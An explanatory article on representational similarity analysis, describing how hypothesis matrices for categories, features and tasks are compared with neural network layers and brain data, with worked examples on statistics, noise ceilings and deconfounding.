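# Testing neural network layers against category, feature and task matrices

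## What is a hypothesis matrix, and where does the practice come from?

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the label "cat", by passing it through a series of layers. Each layer consists of many simple units, and every unit produces a number, its activation, for each input. Engineers choose the network's architecture and its training data, but training determines what the units in the middle layers respond to, and the code doesn't specify it.

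Suppose a researcher suspects that a certain layer separates pictures of animals from pictures of objects. Two animals should then produce similar activations in that layer, and an animal and a hammer should produce different ones. The researcher can write these expectations into a hypothesis matrix (also called a "model RDM" in much of the literature), a square table with one row and one column for each picture, and then measure how well the layer's actual responses fit it. The method of comparison, representational similarity analysis (RSA), comes from neuroscience, where researchers developed it using recordings from monkeys and brain scans of people.

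### From activations to a table of distances

When a network is given an image, a layer with 1,000 units produces a list of 1,000 activations, called the activation pattern for that image. Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013), in *Representational geometry*, treat such a pattern as a point in a space with one dimension for each neuron. For a network, the space has one dimension for each unit, and a hundred images give a hundred points. The arrangement of the points, meaning which images lie close together and which lie far apart, matters more than the position of any single point.

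The representational dissimilarity matrix (RDM) records that arrangement as a square table showing how different the two activation patterns are for each pair of stimuli. The diagonal holds zeros because a pattern does not differ from itself, and the upper half mirrors the lower, so n images yield n(n − 1)/2 separate distances (6 for four images, 4,186 for 92). Entries range from small, for stimuli that the layer's responses barely distinguish, to large, for stimuli that they distinguish strongly.

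The usual measure of difference is the correlation distance, 1 − r, where r is the Pearson correlation between the two patterns across all units. It is 0 for patterns that rise and fall together perfectly, 1 for patterns with no correlation and 2 for exact opposites. The main alternative is the Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between the patterns at each unit. In a layer with three units, the patterns (1, 2, 3) and (2, 4, 6) have a correlation distance of 0, because the second is double the first, but a Euclidean distance of about 3.7. Researchers will therefore prefer the correlation distance if they regard overall strength of response as a nuisance rather than as information.

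Both measures weight every unit equally. Kaniuth and Hebart (2023), in *A method for improving the fit between computational models, brains, and behavior*, contrast this assumption with decoding methods, which may give some units a large weight and others almost none. Much of what an RDM can and cannot show follows from this difference.

### Writing a hypothesis down

A hypothesis can be written as a matrix if it implies which stimuli should be close together and which far apart, even if it is not a working program. *Relating Population-Code Representations between Man, Monkey, and Computational Models* (Kriegeskorte, 2009) makes this point about purely conceptual models. Its example is the categorical model, which predicts that patterns will be similar within a category and dissimilar between categories.

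A category matrix can represent the hypothesis "this layer separates animate from inanimate". For pictures of a horse, a parrot and a hammer, the distance is 0 between the horse and the parrot, and 1 between each of them and the hammer.

A feature matrix is based on visual properties instead. Suppose the photographs of the horse and the hammer are dark, with average brightness 0.2 and 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the photograph of the parrot is bright, at 0.9. Under the hypothesis "this layer arranges pictures by brightness", the distance is 0.1 between horse and hammer, 0.7 between horse and parrot, and 0.6 between parrot and hammer. Horse and hammer are the closest pair here, although they are at the maximum distance of 1 in the category matrix.

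A task matrix needs different rows. Imagine a network that receives a picture and a cue, where the cue determines whether the output should answer "is it alive?" or "is it long?" The same picture can now call for different answers, so each row has to stand for a picture with its cue. A curled-up cat and a stretched-out rope give four rows: cat under "alive" (yes), cat under "long" (no), rope under "alive" (no) and rope under "long" (yes). Here are three hypotheses about the six pairs these rows form.

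| Pair | Picture | Active task | Response due |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat-alive, cat-long | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| cat-alive, rope-alive | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| cat-alive, rope-long | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| cat-long, rope-alive | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| cat-long, rope-long | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| rope-alive, rope-long | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A layer that responds only to the picture would fit the first column of numbers, a layer dominated by the cue would fit the second, and a layer close to the output might well fit the third. A researcher can also build a task matrix from the stimulus dimension that the current cue makes relevant, so that length counts towards the distance under the "long" cue but not under the other cue.

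The numbers in a hypothesis matrix come from one of three places, and it is worth knowing which, because each has its own weakness.

The simplest hypothesis matrices come from the design of the experiment and contain only zeros and ones. Papadimitriou and Prince (2025), in *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training*, used such matrices on two open language models, Pythia 12B and OLMo 7B. They tested the embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for each word at a model's input and output, at 339 checkpoints saved during training. In one of their matrices, two words have distance 0 if they share a part of speech and 1 if they do not. This matrix is easy to understand but crude, because it implies that all nouns are equally alike, which will not be true of any real layer. Papadimitriou and Prince do not expect high correlations, since a very high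 one would mean that the embeddings encode part of speech and hardly anything else. Instead, they compare the values between hypotheses or between stages of training, and include a control matrix that sorts words into meaningless random classes. They also tried a graded version, with distance 0 for two words that share both a part of speech and a dictionary tag, 0.25 for a shared part of speech alone and 0.5 for a shared tag alone.

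Feature matrices more often come from an image descriptor, a program that converts a picture into a list of measurements. The researcher runs it on every image and computes distances between the lists, as for a layer. The list can simply be the raw pixel values. Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte (2014), in *Deep Supervised, but Not Unsupervised, Models May Explain IT Cortical Representation*, included two classic descriptors from computer vision: GIST, which summarises the orientations and scales present in each part of a scene, and SIFT, which describes the edges around local points. The researcher doesn't have to decide by hand which pictures look alike, but does have to choose the descriptor. A poor match with GIST is therefore evidence against visual similarity as GIST measures it, but not against other kinds of visual similarity.

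The third source is people, who rate how similar two items are. Their ratings are averaged and inverted to serve as distances. According to Kriegeskorte's review, reaction times and confusion errors can also provide distances, because people are slow to tell similar things apart and often mix them up. Ratings can be expensive to collect for every pair. The SimLex-999 set, which Papadimitriou and Prince used, covers only 999 pairs of words, a tiny fraction of all possible pairs, so they compared the model with the ratings on those pairs alone. Mur, Meys and colleagues (2013), in *Human Object-Similarity Judgments Reflect and Transcend the Primate-IT Object Representation*, compared judgments about objects with brain activity and found that objects with similar activity patterns in a late visual region also tended to look similar to people. A match of this kind is harder to interpret, because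 a person who rates a wolf and a dog as similar may be going by shape, by kinship or by both, and the rating does not record the reason.

To compare a layer's RDM with a hypothesis matrix, the researcher lists the distances below the RDM's diagonal, lists the matching entries of the hypothesis matrix in the same order, and correlates the two lists. Pearson correlation is suitable when the relation is expected to be linear. Otherwise, a rank correlation such as Spearman's or Kendall's is safer because it uses only the rank order of the distances.

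### Four images, two hypotheses

An invented example shows the whole procedure. The images are a curled-up cat, a snake, a round mug and a rope. The cat and snake are alive, the cat and mug are round, and the snake and rope are long and thin, so animacy and shape vary independently. In *The Animate–Inanimate Distinction*, Proklova, Kaiser and Peelen used pairs like these, including a snake and a rope, to keep shape constant while varying animacy.

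The category matrix has a 0 for cat and snake, a 0 for mug and rope, and a 1 for every other pair. The shape matrix has its 0s for cat and mug and for snake and rope. The last two columns hold the distances in an early and a late layer of an imaginary network.

| Pair | Category matrix | Shape matrix | Early layer | Late layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat, snake | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| cat, mug | 1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
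| cat, rope | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| snake, mug | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| snake, rope | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| mug, rope | 0 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

In the early layer the small distances belong to the pairs that share a shape. In the late layer they belong to the pairs that share a category. The Pearson correlations put numbers on this:

| | Category matrix | Shape matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Early layer | −0.29 | 0.97 |
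| Late layer | 0.88 | −0.05 |

When a matrix contains only zeros and ones, its correlation with a layer's distances can be calculated from the difference between two averages. In the late layer, the four pairs that cross the category line have an average distance of 0.775 and the two pairs within a category have an average of 0.35, a gap of 0.425. The correlation is this gap multiplied by √(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of ones in the matrix (here two thirds), and divided by the standard deviation of the layer's distances, which gives 0.425 × 0.4714 / 0.2285, or 0.88. A high correlation with a category matrix therefore means that pairs from different categories are, on average, much further apart than pairs from the same category, relative to how much the distances vary overall.

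The early layer's category score of −0.29 may reflect how closely it follows shape, rather than any tendency to push members of a category apart. The two hypothesis matrices are themselves correlated at −0.5, because with only four images, no pair can share both a category and a shape. A layer that follows shape closely will therefore score below zero on category whatever else it does. Partial correlation is the standard way to correct for this. Six distances are also far too few for a significance test to mean much, which is one reason real studies use dozens or hundreds of images.

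### The problem that RSA solved

Neuroscientists turned to RSA because comparing a computer model directly with brain data requires matching their units. A laboratory has to decide which unit in the model corresponds to which neuron, or to which voxel, the small block of tissue measured in functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI). Such a correspondence may not exist. Even two people's brains can't be matched neuron by neuron, because they don't have the same number of neurons. In *Representational Similarity Analysis*, Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008) proposed avoiding this matching by giving each system its own RDM over the same set of stimuli and comparing the RDMs. They tried the idea on fMRI data from early visual cortex, where the cortex begins to process an image, and from the fusiform face area, which responds strongly to faces, and related both to models of widely varying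 complexity.

The ideas behind the method are older than its present name. Kriegeskorte's review traces them to mathematical psychology, where Shepard and Chipman were analysing similarity structures in 1970. It also lists a precursor from 2000, in which Laakso and Cottrell compared the hidden units of small artificial neural networks by correlating the distances between their activity patterns.

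Kriegeskorte, Mur and colleagues (2008) made the case for category in *Matching Categorical Object Representations in Inferior Temporal Cortex of Man and Monkey*, published a month after the method paper. They compared how humans and monkeys respond to the same 92 colour photographs in inferior temporal (IT) cortex, the late stage of the primate visual pathway for objects. Each photograph showed a single object on a grey background: a human or animal face or body, a natural object such as a fruit, or an artificial object.

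The monkey data came from earlier recordings by Roozbeh Kiani and his co-workers. Tanaka (2017), in *Object Recognition in Inferotemporal Cortex*, recalls that they recorded from one or two cells at a time in two monkeys, over several months, until they had the responses of 674 cells to 1,084 images. For each of the 92 images in the comparison, the activation pattern was the list of 674 firing rates. The human data came from fMRI scans of four people, with a pattern across 316 voxels in each person. The participants reported colour changes in a small cross at the centre of the screen, which kept their attention off the objects. Kriegeskorte and his co-authors computed the correlation distance between the patterns for every pair of images, separately for each species.

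The two RDMs resembled each other, with a correlation of 0.49 across pairs. In both, the largest distances tended to lie between an animate and an inanimate object. What makes this persuasive is that the division also appeared when the analysis contained no category labels. The team arranged the images on a plane so that distances on the page approximated distances in IT, and separately ran a clustering procedure that merges the most similar images step by step. Both gave the same picture in both species: animate and inanimate formed the main division, and faces and bodies formed groups within the animate half. (Fruit and vegetables fell on the inanimate side, so "animate" here does not mean "biological".)

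The team then measured the strength of the division with a statistic called the category-boundary effect, the average distance between image pairs that cross the animate–inanimate line minus the average distance between pairs that do not. The 0.425 in the four-image example was calculated the same way, except that the team first converted distances to percentiles. The effect was 36 percentile points in human IT. In early visual cortex it was 7, 5 or 2 points, depending on how many voxels they included, and the 2-point effect was not significant.

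Category did not fully explain the distances in IT, though. They also correlated with those in early visual cortex, at 0.38, both within categories and across the category boundary. Kriegeskorte and colleagues think this reflects shape, since all the objects appeared at the same place and size. IT distances also correlated between species within each category, at 0.51 for animate objects and 0.20 for inanimate ones. IT seems to combine a strong category division with a finer arrangement inside each category, and a binary category matrix can capture only the division.

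### What a stated hypothesis buys

Before this, the common approach in fMRI was to average the responses to many faces and to many houses, then look for regions where the averages differed. That shows where the brain processes faces, but not how a region arranges one face relative to another, or relative to a cat. A second approach, pattern classification, uses the detailed pattern of responses but still requires the researcher to sort the stimuli into a few classes beforehand. With an RDM, each picture remains a separate item, and the researcher groups them only when stating a hypothesis. An RDM also makes it more practical to use many pictures. Scanner sessions are short, so showing more pictures means repeating each one fewer times, which makes the estimate for each noisier. Correlating two matrices pools the evidence from all pairs into one number, which can be stable even when every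 individual distance is noisy.

Matrices are more useful still for comparing theories that are hard to tell apart in words. Neuroscientists had disagreed about whether IT represents how objects look or what kind of thing they are, which is hard to settle because things of the same kind usually look alike. Expressed as matrices over the same 92 images, the two positions make different predictions. Kriegeskorte and colleagues built RDMs from the colour images themselves, blurred and greyscale versions, silhouettes, colour histograms, a model of the first visual area of the cortex, and a more elaborate model of intermediate visual processing. None of these reproduced the category clusters. The team cautioned that no list of failures can rule out every possible visual feature, because there are infinitely many. The choice of rival hypotheses remains the weak point of studies of this type.

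A category matrix builds in assumptions about which divisions matter. A researcher who tests only animate against inanimate will learn how well the layer fits that division, but may miss the layer's main division if it lies elsewhere. The 92-image study avoided this by examining the unlabelled arrangement first. Much later work tests a hypothesis without this step. According to the tutorial *Multi-voxel pattern analysis for developmental cognitive neuroscientists*, the most common form of RSA in cognitive neuroscience is now a direct comparison of brain activity with a stimulus feature or a behavioural rating.

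### The same matrix for a network layer

The rows and columns of a category matrix for the 92 images stand for pictures rather than neurons or voxels. The matrix is therefore 92 by 92 whether the system under test is a patch of cortex with 316 voxels or a network layer with a hundred thousand units. A researcher can use the same matrix for both, as long as the network processes the same pictures. The 2008 study ended with an offer to share its images and RDMs with anyone who had a model to test. Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte later used the images to test 37 model representations, which ranged in size from 99 to 2,904,000 units and included the layers of a deep convolutional network, an image-recognition design that applies the same small filters across the whole picture. By then Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, had put the procedure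 into a software package.

A network is, if anything, easier to test than a brain. The experimenter can read every unit, whereas an electrode or a scanner gives a small and indirect sample of the neurons. Once the random elements of training are switched off, the same picture also normally produces the same activations each time. A weak match with a network layer is therefore probably not due to noisy measurement. It is much more likely that the hypothesis is wrong or, as with part of speech in word embeddings, that it covers only a small part of what the layer's responses depend on.

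### How this differs from a linear probe

People who study networks more often use a linear probe than a hypothesis matrix. A probe is a simple classifier trained on a layer's activations to test whether a weighted sum of them reveals a property such as animacy, whereas a matrix tests whether the property dominates the layer's distances. Suppose a layer has 101 units, of which 100 are on for round things and off for long ones, and the last is on for animals and off for everything else. A probe can separate animals from objects perfectly by putting all its weight on the last unit. But that unit barely affects the layer's Euclidean distances, which for the cat, snake, mug and rope correlate at almost exactly 1 with the shape matrix and at −0.50 with the category matrix. Kriegeskorte and Kievit point out that two classes can be linearly separable under many different arrangements of the stimuli,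 and *Statistical inference on representational geometries* describes a linear decoder as showing a single projection of an arrangement that the full distance matrix captures as a whole. In *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026) draw a closely related distinction. They call a response sensitive to a feature if an observer can infer the feature from the response, and specific to it if the feature accounts for most of the variation in the response. The last unit makes the imaginary layer fully sensitive to animacy, but the other hundred keep it from being specific to animacy. Both methods give correct answers here, but reporting only the probe could lead readers to think that the layer is organised around animals, and reporting only the matrix could lead them to think that it holds no information about animals.

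## How are competing hypotheses separated, and when is a match real?

In the four-image example, the late layer correlated at 0.88 with the category matrix and at −0.05 with the shape matrix. The distances show that shape still affects this layer. The cat is closer to the mug (0.7), which is also round, than to the rope (0.9), and the snake is closer to the rope (0.6) than to the mug (0.9). The simple correlation does not reveal this effect because the two hypothesis matrices correlate with each other.

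### Balanced images, unbalanced pairs

That correlation of −0.5 arises even though the design is balanced. One living thing is round and the other is long, and the same is true of the two objects, so an image's category doesn't predict its shape. But RSA works on pairs of images, and no two of these four images share both category and shape.

Adding images creates pairs that share both category and shape, which brings the correlation between the category and shape matrices closer to zero. If N images are spread evenly over the four combinations of category and shape, the correlation is −1/(N − 2), or −0.17 for eight images and −0.03 for 32. With 32 images, eight in each combination, more than a fifth of the pairs share both category and shape.

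Adding more images won't separate category from shape if the two go together in the photographs. Suppose that 14 of 16 animals are round and 14 of 16 objects are long. The category and shape matrices then correlate at 0.55, and the two hypotheses make different predictions for only 112 of the 496 pairs, compared with 256 in the balanced set. Each of those 112 pairs includes one of four exceptional pictures, the two long animals and the two round objects. Any statistical method for separating category from shape will therefore depend on the layer's responses to those four pictures. If both long animals happen to be snakes on grass, the method can't separate the effect of shape from that of grass. Correlating the hypothesis matrices with each other before showing the network any images helps catch this problem while the images are still easy to change.

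### Partial correlation and regression

Partial correlation measures how well one hypothesis fits the layer after removing from both whatever a second hypothesis predicts. Let y be the list of the layer's distances, c the category matrix and s the shape matrix, each written as a list. The partial correlation between the layer and shape, controlling for category, is

r(y, s | c) = [r(y, s) − r(y, c) · r(c, s)] / √[(1 − r(y, c)²) · (1 − r(c, s)²)]

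For the late layer, r(y, s) is −0.052, r(y, c) is 0.877 and r(c, s) is −0.5. The numerator is 0.387 and the denominator is 0.417, so the partial correlation between y and s, controlling for c, is 0.93, compared with a simple correlation of −0.05.

Multiple regression handles both hypotheses at once. It finds the weights b that bring the sum

y = b₀ + b₁c + b₂s

as close as possible to the measured distances, in the sense of the smallest total squared error. The result for the late layer is 0.10 + 0.55c + 0.25s. A difference in category adds 0.55 to the distance between two images, and a difference in shape adds 0.25. For cat and mug, which differ only in category, the formula predicts 0.65, and the actual distance is 0.7. In the early layer the weights are 0.15 for category and 0.65 for shape, so category has a small positive effect there despite its simple correlation of −0.29.

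Regression assumes that the contributions of the hypotheses add up. This holds exactly for squared Euclidean distances, which are sums over units. If some units respond only to category and others only to shape, the layer's RDM is the sum of a category part and a shape part. Jozwik, Kriegeskorte and colleagues (2017) chose squared distances for this reason in *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Outperform Feature-Based But Not Categorical Models*. With correlation distances or plain Euclidean distances, the weights describe the contributions only approximately.

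### Variance partitioning

A related method divides up the explained variance. R² is the share of the variation in the layer's distances that a regression accounts for, so the researcher fits three regressions, one with each hypothesis alone and one with both, and subtracts:

unique to category = R²(c, s) − R²(s)

unique to shape = R²(c, s) − R²(c)

shared = R²(c) + R²(s) − R²(c, s)

In the unbalanced set of 32 images, the category and shape matrices correlate at 0.55. If a layer correlates at 0.6 with category and 0.5 with shape, the two hypotheses together explain 40% of the variance. Only category can account for 15%, and only shape for 4%. The remaining 21%, more than half of the explained variance, is shared and could be due to either property. Further analysis of the same images will not settle which, but new images might.

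The shared part can be negative. In the late layer of the four-image example, category alone explains 77% of the variance, shape alone explains almost none, and the two together explain 97%, so the shared part is −0.20. A negative value means that each hypothesis explains more variance when the other is accounted for than it does alone.

| | Early layer, category | Early layer, shape | Late layer, category | Late layer, shape |
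|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple correlation | −0.29 | 0.97 | 0.88 | −0.05 |
| Partial correlation | 0.83 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Regression weight | 0.15 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| Unique variance | 0.05 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.20 |

In the first column, category uniquely explains only 5% of the variance in the early layer, although its partial correlation is 0.83. The partial correlation is high because shape leaves only 7% of the variance unexplained, and category accounts for most of that remainder. A partial correlation is best reported with the regression weight or the unique variance, because it does not show the size of an effect on its own.

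All of these methods correct only for the hypotheses that the researcher includes, and only as well as the matrices measure them. A shape matrix that divides pictures into round and long leaves out legs, symmetry and the roughness of an outline. If the layer responds to legs, and animals have them more often than objects do, that response will still add to the layer's match with the category matrix.

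### Ties

A category matrix contains only two values, so most of its entries are tied. Because of these ties, it can have a higher rank correlation with a layer's distances than a more detailed hypothesis that orders more of them correctly. Suppose the detailed hypothesis ranks the six distances in the late layer from smallest to largest as follows: mug–rope, cat–snake, cat–mug, cat–rope, snake–rope, snake–mug. Six distances allow 15 pairwise comparisons. The detailed hypothesis gets 12 right and 2 wrong, and the remaining comparison is between two equal distances. The category matrix gets 8 right and makes no prediction about the other 7. Spearman's correlation is still higher for the category matrix, at 0.84 compared with 0.78.

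Kendall's tau-a reverses the order. It subtracts the number of comparisons a hypothesis gets wrong from the number it gets right, then divides by the number of all comparisons, including those where the hypothesis predicts a tie. The detailed hypothesis scores (12 − 2)/15, or 0.67, and the category matrix scores 8/15, or 0.53. Other versions of Kendall's coefficient adjust the denominator for ties, so they penalize a hypothesis less for predicting ties.

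Nili and colleagues showed that the problem can change a study's conclusion. They simulated brain data from a known RDM and tested a set of candidates that included it. The true RDM came out clearly best with tau-a, but two category matrices significantly outperformed it with Spearman's correlation. Because tau-a is slow to compute for large matrices, *Statistical inference on representational geometries* (2023) recommends rho-a instead, which is the average Spearman correlation when all ties are broken at random. A simple formula gives rho-a directly, and in the example it also ranks the detailed hypothesis first, by 0.77 to 0.69.

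Tau-a scores look low to anyone used to ordinary correlations. A layer that perfectly separated two equally large categories would score only about 0.5 with the category matrix, because the matrix predicts a tie in about half of all comparisons.

### Could the match be due to chance?

With 32 images there are 496 distances, and each image contributes to 31 of them. If the network responds oddly to one photograph, perhaps because it is overexposed, all 31 change together. The amount of evidence therefore depends much more on the number of images than on the number of pairs. An ordinary significance test would treat the distances as 496 separate observations, which makes a correlation of just 0.09 significant at the 5% level.

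A permutation test accounts for this dependence. The researcher shuffles the image labels of one matrix, which moves whole rows and columns together, recomputes the correlation, and repeats this thousands of times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that match the hypothesis at least as well as the true labels do. With too few images, the p-value cannot be small. Four images can form two pairs in only three ways, so the p-value for the category matrix in the example cannot fall below one third. Nili and colleagues put the theoretical minimum at seven images, since six allow just 720 orders, and they set their toolbox to require 20. A category matrix has fewer distinct shuffles than orders, because many orders produce the same matrix. For example, eight images in two equal categories have 40,320 orders but only 35 different category matrices.

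The same reasoning applies when the rows stand for people. *Alignment of visual brain encoding models with individual perceptual similarity judgments* (2026) compares tables of similarity between eight participants. The 28 pairs are not independent, so the test shuffles the participants' labels 10,000 times.

Permutation can show only that a layer and a hypothesis are related in some way. A significant result is easy to get, because physically very similar pictures tend to produce similar responses in almost any visual system. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* warns against taking a significant match as support for one particular model, and advises comparing the model's score with those of rival models and with the best achievable score. Permutation is unsuitable for comparing rivals, because shuffling the labels simulates the case where neither hypothesis is related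 to the layer. The researcher needs to simulate the case where both fit equally well, or estimate how much the difference between their scores would vary across sets of images.

The bootstrap estimates how much the difference between two hypotheses' scores would vary with a different set of images. It draws a new set at random from the original, with replacement, so some images appear more than once and others not at all. The researcher computes both scores on the new set, takes the difference, and repeats the procedure many times. A repeated image has a distance of zero from its copy in every matrix, which would inflate every hypothesis's score, so the researcher has to leave those entries out. If the difference keeps changing sign, the ranking of the two hypotheses probably depends on the particular images chosen.

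Ignoring variation between stimuli can lead to false positives, where one model is wrongly found to be better. The 2023 paper reports a simulation with two models that performed equally well over 1,000 stimuli but were tested on a smaller sample. When the tests allowed for differences between people but not between stimuli, the false positive rate rose with the number of people, reaching 60% with 40 people. Adding people makes the result more precise for those particular stimuli, but it doesn't remove any advantage one model has because of which stimuli were chosen. Likewise, training 40 copies of a network from different random starts should not make up for a poor choice of images.

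Allowing for both sources requires some care. If the researcher resamples people and stimuli together, measurement noise enters the estimated variance three times. Resampling only people, or only stimuli, includes it once each. The paper therefore combines the three estimates as

V = 2(V_people + V_stimuli) − V_both

which leaves the noise counted once (2 × 2 − 3 = 1). In simulations the corrected estimate was accurate from about 20 people and 40 stimuli upwards.

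Resampling should also keep related items together. *Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?* (2026) resamples participants and scenes, and keeps variants of one scene, such as an upright face and its inverted version, together. It also resamples whole families of models, since two versions of the same image generator are hardly independent. Likewise, a researcher who shows a network 20 objects from five angles each should resample the 20 objects rather than the 100 pictures.

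Testing 50 layers against 10 hypotheses takes 500 tests, and about 25 of them would pass the 5% threshold by chance if no real relation existed. *Topological Representational Similarity Analysis in Brains and Beyond* (2024) recommends caution about multiple comparisons. Whether RSA is the right method depends on the data. *No Universal Winner in Model Selection* (2025) compares it with regression that predicts the responses themselves, by counting how often each method identifies the model that generated a simulated dataset. As the title indicates, neither method is best in every case.

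### The highest score a hypothesis can reach

Brain measurements are noisy, and people differ, so even a perfect hypothesis would not match every participant's RDM. The noise ceiling estimates how well it could do. For the upper bound, researchers rescale the participants' RDMs to suit the chosen correlation, average them, and correlate the average with each participant's RDM. No single matrix can fit this group better, but the estimate is too high because the average includes each participant's own noise. For the lower bound, they correlate each participant's RDM with the average of the others, which gives an estimate that is slightly too low.

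The meaning of a score depends on the ceiling, which is the most that any model could explain. Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues (2021), in *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well*, compared nine image-recognition networks with fMRI data from 24 people who viewed 62 images. The best versions of the networks explained about 8% of the variance in individual people's RDMs. The ceiling was 16%, so the networks explained about half of what was possible.

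A single trained network has no measurement noise, so its noise ceiling is 1, or the highest value that ties permit if the researcher uses tau-a. Researchers can get a more useful ceiling by training the same network several times from different random starts and treating the copies as participants. This ceiling measures how much of a layer's arrangement all the copies share, and a general hypothesis about the architecture or the training task can't be expected to explain more than that.

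### Weighting the units

In weighted RSA, the units no longer count equally. The researcher looks for the weights that bring the layer's distances as close as possible to a target, which can be brain data, human judgments or a hypothesis matrix. The weighted squared distance between images i and j is

d²(i, j) = Σ wₖ (xᵢₖ − xⱼₖ)²

where xᵢₖ is the activation of unit k for image i, and no weight wₖ may be negative.

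Jozwik and colleagues applied this to human similarity judgments of the 92 images from the monkey and human study. They computed a separate RDM for each unit in a network's late layers and for each feature map (the outputs of one filter across the whole picture) in its convolutional layers. They then used a regression that penalised large weights to find the best combination of these RDMs. They fitted the weights on 84 images at a time, which gives 3,486 distances, fewer than the 4,096 units in some of the layers they tested. A regression with that many weights can overfit and match almost anything, so they measured success only on the distances among the 8 held-out images, and repeated the procedure until they had a prediction for every pair. It is important to hold out whole images and not just pairs, because the images in a held-out pair could otherwise still appear in the training pairs.

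An unweighted comparison tests whether the layer's distances already follow the hypothesis, while a weighted one tests whether they could follow it if some units counted for more. In the earlier example of a layer with 100 units for roundness and one for animals, the unweighted match with the category matrix was −0.50, but giving the animal unit all the weight makes the match perfect. Weighted RSA is therefore much like a linear probe, and a high weighted score is not evidence that the property dominates the layer.

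Comparing scores with and without feature weighting can be informative. Storrs and colleagues suggest that a network may have "the right features in the wrong proportions". Their trained networks explained about a fifth of the explainable variance in human IT without weighting the features within each layer (the paper gives both 0.19 and 0.21), and 0.48 with it. Both scores used fitted weights to combine the layers. For networks with random weights, feature weighting raised the figure only from 0.12 to 0.21. Training on object recognition seems to produce useful features without giving them the prominence they have in the brain. The choice of score depends on the study's purpose. For example, a study of whether a certain training set leads to brain-like proportions should leave the features unweighted, because fitting would adjust the proportions being tested.

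### Similarity that was there from the start

Two nearly identical photographs will produce similar activations in the first layers of almost any network, trained or not. If the animal photographs in an image set have similar pixel patterns, an early layer will match the category matrix to some extent even before training.

Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) showed how strong this effect can be in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*. They used centred kernel alignment (CKA), a close relative of RSA that also compares two tables of similarities between inputs. They made two random networks by adding heavy noise to every parameter of ResNet-18, a convolutional network trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs. For 20 small test photographs, the first layers of the two random networks had a CKA similarity of 0.99. The first layers of the original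 network and a copy trained further on similar photographs had a similarity of only 0.95, although these two networks should have been far more alike.

Their remedy is to compute a table K₀ of the similarities between the raw inputs and subtract the best-fitting multiple of it from each network's table K:

K′ = K − αK₀, where α = Σ K₀K / Σ K₀²

Regressing input similarity out of the tables and comparing the remainders reduced the random pair's score to 0.43 and the related pair's to 0.72, so the related pair correctly scores higher. Like partial correlation, this method controls for input similarity. A researcher can test a category matrix in the same way by adding a matrix of pixel distances to the regression.

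The correction works mainly in early layers. Cui and colleagues tested whether pairs of trained networks scored higher than pairs of random ones. When the random networks came from added noise, RSA identified 18% of the trained pairs in the first block of layers and none in the second. With the correction, it identified all of them in both blocks. From the third block on, it identified almost none with or without the correction. Cui and colleagues note that the method assumes a linear effect of the input, which may not hold after many layers of processing. The correction can also remove too much. If a network has learned to rely on a brightness difference that separates animals from objects, subtracting pixel similarity will also subtract part of what the network learned.

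An untrained network is another control. It has the same architecture and receives the same images, so its score includes any effect, linear or not, that the filters and the pooling of neighbouring responses have on input similarity. The difference between the trained and untrained scores is the contribution of training. Storrs and colleagues built their baselines by replacing each layer's weights with random numbers with the same mean and spread. The benefit of training was modest. When they tested layers one at a time, without weighting, only five of the nine networks had any layer that matched human IT significantly better after training, even by a lenient standard. Training had a clearer effect on how the match varied across layers. Untrained networks matched IT about equally well at every depth, whereas in trained networks the match peaked between half and three quarters of the way from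 input to output.

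## Does category structure grow with depth in networks trained on labelled images?

An image-recognition network starts from pixels, where a white cat can resemble a white mug more than it resembles a black cat, and ends with a label that separates cats from mugs. Category structure should therefore increase somewhere between the first layer and the last. Storrs and colleagues found that trained networks match human IT best in their later-middle layers. This fits the expectation but doesn't confirm it, because IT represents shape as well as category, and a layer could match it on shape alone.

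A direct test requires fitting category matrices to each layer. Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte did this in 2014 for AlexNet, the convolutional network that won the ImageNet image-recognition contest in 2012. AlexNet is long out of date, but the study separates questions that still arise with newer networks.

### Twenty-eight simpler models

The study used 96 photographs, half of which show people or animals. Ninety-two came from the comparison of humans and monkeys, and there were no monkey recordings for the other four.

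The researchers compared AlexNet with 27 simpler models. Sixteen involved no training, including the raw colour image, the object's silhouette, and the GIST and SIFT descriptors. Nine learned from unlabelled images, including several stages of HMAX, a model that imitates the primate visual pathway. The other two learned to tell animate from inanimate, but from only 884 labelled images. The researchers also joined all 27 into one combined model, giving each an equal share, in case their features worked better together.

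None of these models came close to explaining human IT. The noise ceiling, measured by Kendall's tau-a, lay between 0.26 and 0.48. The combined model scored 0.17, the highest of the 28, and the raw colour image scored 0.02, which was not significant. Many of the models grouped the human faces together, but the faces were mostly frontal views of about the same size, so they look alike even as silhouettes. IT also groups human faces with animal faces, and inanimate objects that look nothing like one another. The simpler models largely lacked both groupings.

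### Measuring how categorical an RDM is

To measure category structure, Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte wrote ten category matrices, each grouping the members of a single category. Two covered animate and inanimate images, and two covered natural and artificial objects. The other six covered faces and bodies, with separate matrices for human ones, non-human ones and both together. They then used regression to find the weighted sum of the ten matrices, plus a constant, that came closest to a given RDM. The categories are nested (a human face is also a face, and animate), so the fitted weights show the level at which a layer groups its images.

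The categoricality index is the squared correlation between this fitted sum and the RDM. It measures the share of the variance in the distances that the categories explain. For the late layer of the four-image example, fitting one animate and one inanimate matrix gives an index of 0.78.

The early layer in that example scores 0.10, although each image is closer on average to the images in the other category than to the other image in its own. Squaring the correlation removes its sign, so a low but positive index doesn't guarantee that members of a category lie close together. That has to be checked using the fitted weights.

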